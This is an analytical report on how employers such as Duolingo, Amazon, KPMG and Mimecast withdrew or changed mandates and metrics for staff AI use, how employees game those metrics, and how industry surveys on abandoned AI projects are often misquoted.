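The public objected mainly to the idea of AI replacing people. Commenters criticised AI under every recent post on Duolingo's TikTok and Instagram accounts, and the top comment on one video asked for "real people running the company", according to *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* (Ivanova, 2025). On May 22 von Ahn replied on LinkedIn, "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do", and said that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. He admitted that his memo had not been clear (Willison, *Luis von Ahn on LinkedIn*).

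Ivanova calls this a 180-degree turn, but von Ahn withdrew none of the five rules. He reassured employees, but the memo had announced that Duolingo would replace contractors. In August he said that the memo "did not give enough context" and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*).

Duolingo probably lost some users over the row. Daily active users grew by 40% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, at the low end of the company's expectations and down from 60% a year earlier. Von Ahn told investors that his comments about AI had held growth back. But growth slowed to 30% by the fourth quarter, and executives expected it to slow further, Customer Experience Dive reports. A boycott in the spring does not easily explain a slowdown that lasted all year, and an app with more than 50 million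 daily users has fewer new people to attract.

### What Duolingo withdrew in 2026

Von Ahn disclosed the reversal in early April 2026 on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl. Staff had started to ask, "Do you just want us to use AI for AI's sake?", according to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews* (2026). He told them that the priority was doing the job as well as possible, and that where AI can't help, "I'm not going to force you to do that". He said the company had been trying to push something "that in some cases did not fit" instead of holding people accountable for outcomes (quoted in Munis).

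Of the reasons executives have given for a rollback, von Ahn's is the clearest statement that AI did not fit some of the work. The public backlash explains Duolingo's clarification of May 2025 better than it explains the change to reviews, though headlines tend to merge the two events. Users were angry about the replacement of people, but Duolingo kept its limit on contractors and dropped the rule that its own staff had questioned. Von Ahn gave no date for the change to reviews, so it is unclear whether managers ever rated anybody under the old rule.

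Entrepreneur reports that von Ahn is keeping the other constraints, but it names only the one on contractors. If the rule on new positions also stands, a manager who wants another engineer must still show that the team can't automate more of its work, which gives the manager a reason to ask who is using AI.

A few months before the interview, Duolingo also made AI use compulsory for a day. Everyone at the company, including the human-resources staff, had to build an app by prompting AI, without writing any code. A one-day requirement like this gets people to try the tool without setting a monthly quota that they could meet with needless use.

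The company put more effort into teaching. In the summer of 2025 it set aside two hours every Friday for learning AI tools, and engineers met every week or two to show one another what had and hadn't worked. Natalie Glance, the head of engineering, said that 80% of engineers used an AI tool on an average day (IT Brew's *What 'AI first' looks like at Duolingo* (2025)). With use that high, few engineers were left who might start using AI because of a rule in performance reviews.

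Duolingo engineer Sarah Deitke described the later stages at QCon London in March 2026. According to the abstract of her talk, *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026), Duolingo had trained more than 300 engineers through live sessions, office hours and internal tool trials, and the goal "wasn't simply increasing usage". The company also built dashboards to monitor AI, so it can presumably still see how much engineers use it.

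That training prepared engineers to accept AI in code review. Duolingo's software now scores the risk of each pull request and approves about 10% of them automatically. According to the abstract, the system halved the time developers wait. The summary published with the recording of *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) reports that the time to merge a pull request fell by a third, from 18 hours to 12, and that defects did not increase. Both figures come from Duolingo and may measure different waits.

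Von Ahn remains enthusiastic about AI in general. Two employees who could neither program nor play chess used AI to build the first version of Duolingo's chess course, which he says seven million people now use daily. In the same interview, he said that AI-written code can be hard to debug and that AI does not reliably write stories for learners. These views give him good reason to offer the tools widely and to stop grading employees on using them.

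### Amazon's "finding, not a failing"

Amazon kept measuring AI use but changed its advice on how to interpret the results. Its most senior engineers were revising the role guideline, which describes what the company expects of a software developer. They had kept particular technologies out of it for two decades, and debated whether to make an exception for AI. They concluded that any definition of good AI practice would look out of date within a year, so the new guideline focuses on an engineer's impact on customers, the business and the team. The advice about measuring AI use is in the memo that Amazon published with the guideline on October 27, 2026.

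Amazon's engineering leaders write that counts of tokens, tool adoption and code changes are "disconnected from what matters", and that they do harm when someone uses them "as a target instead of a measure" (Terkowitz). This restates Goodhart's law. Chasing tokens costs money, which conflicts with Amazon's principle of frugality, and counting lines of code rewards long programs, which conflicts with its principle of "invent and simplify". Amazon had closed KiroRank five months earlier but kept its weekly usage target, so its leaders are warning against something the company does.

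Amazon's leaders still say the counts correlate with results, and they argue partly that people who are not adopting AI "or increasing output metrics" are falling behind. If falling behind means making fewer code changes, that argument is close to circular, because the leaders have just listed code changes among the flawed measures. Amazon published no figures with the memo, so outsiders can't check the correlation.

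The harder problem is the advice to watch the lowest tenth of AI users. Everyone can meet a fixed target, but there is always a lowest tenth. Suppose that Ines, the hypothetical engineer, works in a team of ten, and her nine colleagues each give an agent 30 to 60 tasks a week. Ines gives it 12 because she is untangling an old payment system that the agent keeps breaking. She uses AI every week, so she counts towards the 80%, but she is also the lowest tenth of her team. She documents why the agent does not help and her manager agrees, but she is still the lowest tenth the next month.

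Colleagues who see this happen can protect themselves by using slightly more AI than somebody else, as some Salesforce developers did by aiming just above their team's average. The advice then works like a ranking that puts the lowest users at risk.

How much this matters depends on whether managers compare teams or individuals. In Tilo's account, they look for teams with low adoption, which may be a sign of old code or poor tools that a company would want to know about. In Osmonbekov's, they compare people within a team, so the lowest tenth of a team of ten is a single identifiable person.

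Neely (2026), who advises companies on technology, describes the tension in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*: "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." He accepts that somebody has to look at the people who use AI least. But he worries that engineers who think adoption figures shape careers will tell one another that a tool failed and tell their managers that it is going well. Leaders would then run the programme on evidence that leaves out failures.

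Managers who never ask low users why they use AI so little won't hear about its failures, and Amazon's leaders do praise engineers who can explain where AI doesn't help. The leaders are also right to ask whether the heaviest users' delivery has kept pace, since some may be padding their totals. The advice about the lowest tenth of users would be harmless if a documented finding that AI doesn't help took an engineer off the list, or if Amazon kept the counts out of performance reviews. The leaders promise neither. They ask engineers who report such a finding to "work to find solutions", so those engineers have more to discuss and are not exempt. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that employees who "become conversant in AI" will be well positioned, according to The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026).

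### New incentives at KPMG, Omnisend and Mimecast

By the summer, other employers were adjusting what they reward. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) linked the change to costs that companies were starting to feel. Few of these employers were losing confidence in AI. The Star reports that 94% of senior executives in a survey published in January by the consultancy BCG planned to keep investing in AI even if it did not pay off in 2026.

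KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, still measures how often employees use AI but now also measures productivity gains. In late 2025 it gave its US advisory division, about 10,000 people, a dashboard that records both and lets employees compare their AI use with colleagues'. Many of them have a usage target of 75%, according to People Matters' *KPMG sets 75% AI usage target for employees via internal dashboard*. The firm also decided to rate staff on AI use in annual reviews, which an opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *KPMG AI Use Metric a Necessary Professional Services Wakeup Call* (2025), called long overdue. McCann (2026), in *KPMG Introduces Employee AI Tracking to Move From Adoption to Productivity*, sees the addition of productivity gains as a shift from getting people to try AI towards getting them to use it well.

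Some staff had already found a way around the first measure. A KPMG employee said that "many, including me, would just type random questions" to meet a once-a-day quota (Going Concern's *Big 4 Firm With AI Quotas*). In *Why Don’t Most Employees Get More Value from AI* (2026), KPMG itself argues that adoption is no longer the constraint and that companies lack clearly defined habits they can teach, which a daily prompt quota does not supply.

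Omnisend and Mimecast both want to reward results but define them differently. Omnisend, which sells marketing software, announced raises of 2% to 4% in April 2026 for outstanding AI users. Munis reports that it judges them by the time and money their AI use saves, the tangible outcomes, and how many colleagues adopt their methods. Mimecast gives no credit for time saved. It ties bonuses partly to company-wide results, and Tim Seamans told Stoller that those targets do not require AI but are "almost unachievable" without rethinking the work around AI.

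Seamans also advises companies against prescribing how employees should apply AI. He estimates that simply handing out the tools improves work by 10% to 15%, while reorganising the work brings a tenfold return. The lower figure is believable, but Seamans offered no data for the higher one, and even the company in He and colleagues' study, which had an unlimited budget, only doubled its pull requests.

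Mimecast gives larger token allowances to employees who earn higher AI certificates, an incentive other companies could copy cheaply. It directs spending to people who have had some training, and employees who do not want to use AI gain nothing by pretending to be interested, because the reward is more access to AI.

### Can staff game the new measures?

Employees can inflate all of these measures to some degree, but the closer a measure is to what the company sells, the easier it is to raise it honestly compared with inflating it.

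Time saved is among the weakest measures. To calculate it, an employee has to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first experiment misjudged their own speed even with no raise at stake. At Omnisend, a generous guess could be worth 2% to 4% of salary. Money saved is easier to check, at least where it shows up as a cancelled contract or a smaller invoice.

Counts of finished work are harder to inflate than token counts. An executive whose company planned to spend hundreds of millions on AI in 2026 told Tan that it now counts "agentic work units", meant to measure output. But if an agent earns a unit for each completed task, engineers can raise the count by splitting a job into smaller tasks, just as they could split a pull request. Amazon's normalised deployments have the same weakness, and someone also has to decide which code was useful.

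Customer results are closer to what companies want. The online shop could judge Ines by how many shoppers complete an order, and prompting an AI more would not by itself raise that number. She could still raise it in a harmful way, for example by letting the page accept expired discount codes, which brings in orders but loses money. The bigger problem is working out what caused a result, which is partly why Amazon turned to counting tokens. Duolingo's chief executive blamed his own memo for lost growth but could not say how much of the slowdown it had caused, and one engineer's share of a result like that can't be calculated.

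A company-wide bonus such as Mimecast's is the hardest to game and gives each person the least reason to try. Take a firm of 2,000 people that puts a tenth of any extra profit into a bonus pool and divides it equally. An engineer whose idea earns the firm $100,000 adds $10,000 to the pool and receives:

$10,000 ÷ 2,000 = $5

When bonuses depend on company results, employees can benefit from their colleagues' work without doing their share, which economists call the free-rider problem. This may be why Mimecast, which tied bonuses to company results, still sends managers regular reports on each employee's AI use.

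That leaves managers' judgement, which Duolingo now relies on and Meta's new guidance gives more room. A manager can ignore a padded total and allow for a month spent on code that agents can't handle. But managers get much of their information from the people they are judging, who may exaggerate, as many workers in Visier's survey admitted doing. Judgement also takes time. A manager with eight engineers can read some of their work, but a manager with as many as 50 people, as in one Meta unit, can't and will probably go back to whatever metric is available.

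### Ten rollbacks compared

The best-documented rollbacks at companies that pushed AI use or had let it grow freely fall into the five kinds like this:

| Kind of rollback | Company and date | What it reversed | What it kept | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the requirement | Duolingo, disclosed April 2026 | AI use in performance reviews | Limit on contractors; training | AI did not fit some of the work |
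| Dropped the requirement | Meta, September 2026 | Token use and adoption in reviews | AI tools | Results count, with or without AI |
| Changed or lowered the measure | Chinese medical-device company, from July 2025 | Target of 200 queries a month | Target of 100 | Branches complained about the time |
| Changed or lowered the measure | Amazon, May 2026 | KiroRank leaderboard | 80% weekly target | The ranking had done its job; padding cost money |
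| Changed or lowered the measure | Amazon, October 2026 | Reliance on token counts as a yardstick | The counts and the 80% target | The counts are flawed |
| Capped spending | Uber, public in June 2026 | Unlimited token use | All the tools, with higher limits on request | Cost |
| Capped spending | Citi, June 2026 | Access to three of the strongest models | Other models | Those models drove consumption |
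| Replaced a tool | Microsoft, May 2026 | Most Claude Code licences in one division | Anthropic's models inside Copilot CLI | Copilot CLI is a product it can shape |
| Added checks | Amazon Web Services, after December 2025 | Changes to live systems without a colleague's review | Kiro | A failure it blamed on user error |
| Added checks | Amazon's retail business, March 2026 | Lighter approval for 335 critical systems | 80% weekly target | A run of outages |

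KPMG, Omnisend and Mimecast are missing because they withdrew nothing, and Shopify and Coinbase because their demands still stand.

These ten cases don't show how often each kind occurs, because they are only the ones that journalists and researchers happened to document. Amazon has four rows partly because reporters follow it closely. A company that quietly stopped asking about AI use in reviews would probably never appear in the list, so dropped requirements may be more common than two in ten.

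The two companies that dropped a requirement had little left to gain from it, because AI use among their engineers was already high. Neither has published figures on AI use since, and neither case shows what happens when an employer withdraws a mandate while half its engineers still refuse to use AI. The nearest evidence comes from the medical-device company, where halving the quota did not visibly discourage new users.

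## How common are rollbacks across industry?

Nobody knows how many companies have withdrawn an AI mandate, because the main industry surveys of 2026 did not cover this. They did cover related events, such as dropping pilot projects or scaling back AI agents, which are common. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), about a quarter of senior leaders said their organisation had scaled back agents because of cost. But the share of employees who use AI kept rising, and most companies planned to spend more on it.

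### What each survey counted

KPMG came closest to asking about rollbacks. Between late April and late May 2026, it surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories, all at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue. It asked whether their organisation had "questioned, delayed, or scaled back" its use of AI agents because the expected costs began to outweigh the value.

| Answer | Share |
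|---|---|
| Scaled back or narrowed deployment | 24% |
| Delayed or paused further rollout | 25% |
| Questioned the decision but changed nothing | 22% |
| Costs and value remain in line | 24% |
| No agents yet | 5% |

KPMG combines the first two answers and describes 49% of organisations as having "rephased" their agents. UC Today's article on the survey, *KPMG*, reported that 49% had "already scaled back", about twice the share who chose that answer. A delay can still end in a full launch, so only the 24% who said they had scaled back clearly reported a rollback, and even they may have kept most of their agents.

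The question also offered cost as the only motive, so a leader whose company had withdrawn an agent for making mistakes had no suitable answer. And an agent that processes invoices has little to do with whether engineers must use AI. Nearly two thirds of the same leaders said their organisation would consider incentives to encourage staff to use AI more. About 40% already had usage or token budgets. That figure is the closest thing to an estimate of how many companies limit spending, but it is probably too high because some budgets only alert a manager.

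The most widely quoted figures come from S&P Global, a financial data and research company. In its newest survey, S&P Global (2026) found that companies had ended an average of 26% of their AI initiatives. Utilities and oil and gas companies had ended 34%, including 9% that they shut down after putting them into use. About three quarters of the cancelled projects in that sector ended before companies put them into use.

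S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) describes the previous edition, a survey of 1,006 people in October and November 2024. On average, they estimated that their organisation abandoned 46% of its AI proofs of concept, or small trials, before production, and 42% of companies abandoned most of their trials, up from 17% a year earlier. The newer figure of 26% is a share of all initiatives rather than of trials, so the drop does not show that companies have become better at finishing projects.

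Two reports from June 2026 differ even more. According to Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026), 74% of enterprises in a global survey had rolled back a customer-facing agent after launching it. A company with thirty agents counts toward the 74% if it rolled back one, and in software, "rolling back" can also mean restoring the previous version until somebody fixes a fault. NewKerala reported a figure of 18% from CambrianEdge.ai, apparently a seller of AI tools. That figure refers to whole initiatives that ran into quality failures or adoption problems.

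### One set of cancellations, five percentages

Percentages like these depend heavily on the denominator, the total that the cancelled projects are a share of. Suppose that five companies have these records over a year:

| Company | Pilots | Pilots dropped | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| C | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| D | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| E | 0 | – | – |

Together they dropped 17 of 64 pilots. All of these statements about them are true:

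- Of the companies that ran pilots, 50% dropped most of them (two of four).
- Of all the companies, 40% dropped most of their pilots (two of five).
- The average company with pilots dropped 46% of them (75, 60, 40 and 10, divided by four).
- The companies dropped 27% of all pilots (17 of 64).
- If they also had 36 AI tools already in everyday use, they dropped 17% of all their AI projects (17 of 100).

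The 46% is much higher than the 27% because averaging across companies gives A's four pilots as much weight as D's forty. S&P Global's 46% is also an average across companies, while its 42% resembles the first statement. A headline writer who wants AI to look like a failure can cite the 50%, and a supplier can cite the 17%.

The five companies could all have kept the same requirements for their staff. Company B could drop six pilots and still require every engineer to use a coding agent each week. It could also cancel unused licences without changing anyone's work. Licences for general assistants are an obvious target for cuts. Anushree Verma, an analyst at Gartner, told ITPro that such assistants benefit employees but bring no measurable return on investment, unlike tools for one specific workflow. Some pilots should also end, since trials are meant to find out cheaply which ideas do not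 work.

### Forecasts repeated as findings

Gartner (2025) predicted in June that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. In the same announcement, Gartner reported a poll of 3,412 people who had attended one of its webinars, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while 31% were waiting or unsure.

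AlgeriaTech (2026), citing another outlet's coverage, misreports Gartner's 40% cancellation forecast as a finding from more than 3,400 organisations that had invested in agents. The poll surveyed individuals, only 61% of whom worked somewhere that had invested, and did not ask about cancellations. The article also says the forecast "is playing out largely as predicted", but the forecast is for the end of 2027, and Gartner has not published the count of cancelled projects needed to confirm it.

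In May 2026, Gartner (2026) made a second forecast, that 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 after an incident exposes gaps in how the companies govern them. The first forecast's 40% was a share of projects, not companies, so neither forecast supports the other. Demoting an agent means giving it less freedom, for example by requiring a person to approve each action. Amazon's cloud business did something similar when it kept its coding agent but required a colleague's review for changes to live systems.

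The number of agents can also grow enormously despite a high cancellation rate. ITPro reports another Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. If that company cancelled 40% of them, it would still have more than 90,000.

In 2024, Gartner similarly predicted that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the proof-of-concept stage by the end of 2025, according to APMdigest. S&P Global's average of 46% in late 2024 was already higher, but it covered trials of every kind of AI, so it doesn't show whether Gartner was right.

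### Do most AI projects fail?

The claim that most AI projects fail usually rests on a few numbers that mean something narrower in the original report. Dharmesh Singh (2026), chief executive of the AI supplier Aevon.ai, adds in the headline of *42% of Companies Abandoned Their AI Projects in 2025* that most of the other 58% have nothing in production either. The 42% comes from a 2024 S&P Global survey and refers to companies that had abandoned most of their trials, so some of those trials may have succeeded. The same survey found that 60% of organisations investing in AI had already put generative AI into use.

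Anaconda, which sells software for building AI systems, makes a different mistake. It writes that the average organisation abandoned 46% of its trials, "up from 17%". But the 17% is the share of companies that abandoned most of their trials a year earlier, and that share rose to 42%.

That increase from 17% to 42% is still large, and S&P Global asked the same question in both years. The firm blames the increase on pressure to deliver projects quickly, as the share of organisations using generative AI throughout the business rose from 13% to 27%. Staff resistance also seems to play a part. Respondents with above-average failure rates were 36% more likely than the whole sample to name it as a concern. One manager at a manufacturer described "constantly pushing the brakes" on AI goals set by executives, because the available products seemed no better than free ChatGPT.

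Other well-known figures do not hold up as failure rates:

- **78%.** The software company Orgvue surveyed more than 1,100 senior decision-makers and announced that 78% of organisations had seen AI projects fail or stall. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds*, 35% reported failures and 43% had projects still in pilot. A project still in pilot has not failed.
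- **80%.** The research institute RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Interviews like these can identify causes but can't measure a rate, and RAND's 2024 report attributes the 80% to "some estimates" rather than to its own work.
- **95%.** A 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA is the source of the claim that 95% of companies get no return from generative AI. For AI tools built for a specific task, it found that 60% of organisations had considered one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes many that never tried.

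The MIT report also found that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*). Cancelling licences may therefore only move some AI use to personal accounts, out of the employer's sight.

Most of the organisations behind these numbers earn money from the problem they describe. KPMG, Gartner and EY sell advice, and Orgvue, Anaconda and Aevon.ai sell software. Advisers benefit when customers believe that AI is worth having and that most companies get it wrong, and survey reports tend to support both beliefs. KPMG found that organisations where the chief executive is accountable for AI reported an established return more than three times as often as others (14% against 4%), and its report ends with a page on how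 KPMG can help. The finding may be correct, but executives are also keener to be accountable for projects that succeed.

### Use kept rising

Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Half said they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, up from 46% the previous quarter, and 13% said they used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). By the third quarter the shares were 53% and 16%, Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Between the two surveys, Uber, Citi, Microsoft and Meta all restricted AI tools or loosened demands that employees use them.

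Someone who asked a chatbot to rewrite three emails in a year would count as using AI "a few times a year." The rise in daily use is better evidence that AI has become part of people's work. But neither figure isolates software engineers or separates employees who chose to use AI from those who use it because a manager insists.

Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). This is consistent with Gallup's 53% because most businesses are small, while many employees work for large ones. For example, if nine shops with ten employees each don't use AI and one company with 910 employees does, only 10% of the businesses use AI, but 91% of the employees work for one that does. Among computing and publishing firms, which employ many software engineers, the Census share is above 60%.

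In Stack Overflow's survey, 73% of developers who use coding assistants use them daily. That share could stay high even if many other developers gave the tools up. Company-level data point to growth, mainly at large firms. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten organisations overall were scaling up coding agents, and nearly a third had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

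Companies also plan to spend more on AI. In a survey of 1,303 people at companies with revenue of at least $50 million, which Gartner (2026) reported in September, 85% of business function leaders planned to increase AI spending in 2026. About 11% of organisations did not know what the function had spent the year before, so some of those plans have a weak basis. TechSpot (2026) reports the 85% alongside Gartner's finding that only 3% of organisations are getting cost savings from AI.

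HCAMag's *7 in 10 employers ready to cut AI budgets* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of 2,850 senior executives surveyed for the employment company G-P were prepared to cut AI budgets if they missed their 2026 goals. In July, EY (2026) found that most senior leaders in its US survey were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. Both findings describe intentions, and reconsidering can simply mean choosing a cheaper model. By late summer, planned investment was rising, according to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), which surveyed 2,131 leaders.

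### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Surveys that count abandoned projects seldom record the reasons in detail. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 academic and other publications and sorted the reasons for stopping or never starting an AI system into six groups. They then applied these groups to real cases.

One set of cases came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal, and 91 of those involved a system that an organisation had actually abandoned. The other set came from 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Most cases involved more than one reason for abandonment.

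| Reason | Examples | Database cases (of 91) | Practitioners' cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from people affected | Public backlash, objections from employees | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | Data protection rules, liability | 37 | 1 |
| Trouble in development | Poor data, weak performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | New priorities, lack of support from leaders | 10 | 9 |
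| Limited resources | Cost, computing power, expertise | 4 | 9 |

The paper's text and summary table differ on four of the database counts, by up to seven cases, but both show the same pattern. Cases that reach the news involve harm to the public, and 85% of them ended after the system had gone into use. Practitioners mostly described less public endings, often before launch, because of weak data, money or a change of plan. The seventeen practitioner cases came from an open call, so they can't show how common each reason is, but they do show that news reports miss many endings of this kind.

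The company rollbacks resemble the practitioners' cases more than the database's. The spending caps at Uber and Citi match limited resources. The outages that led Amazon to tighten its checks are similar to trouble in development, as is Duolingo's admission that AI did not fit some of the work. The medical-device company halved its quota partly because employees objected. Chappidi and Singh cite Klarna's change of course as an example of shifting priorities. None of these companies cited ethical concerns, the most common reason in the database.

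The list doesn't include gaming, because Chappidi and Singh studied systems that organisations build or run, and these have no quotas for staff to fake. A mandate can go wrong because staff game its quotas, even when the tool works and the company can afford it.

The study also found that abandoned systems often come back. It excluded some of the database's suspensions from its count because the owner had resumed the system later or in another place, as Uber did when it suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Several practitioners expected their organisation to try again under better conditions, such as "more time". A survey taken in one month can't distinguish a permanent end from a pause, and some of the 25% of KPMG's respondents who had delayed or paused their agents in May may well have launched them since.
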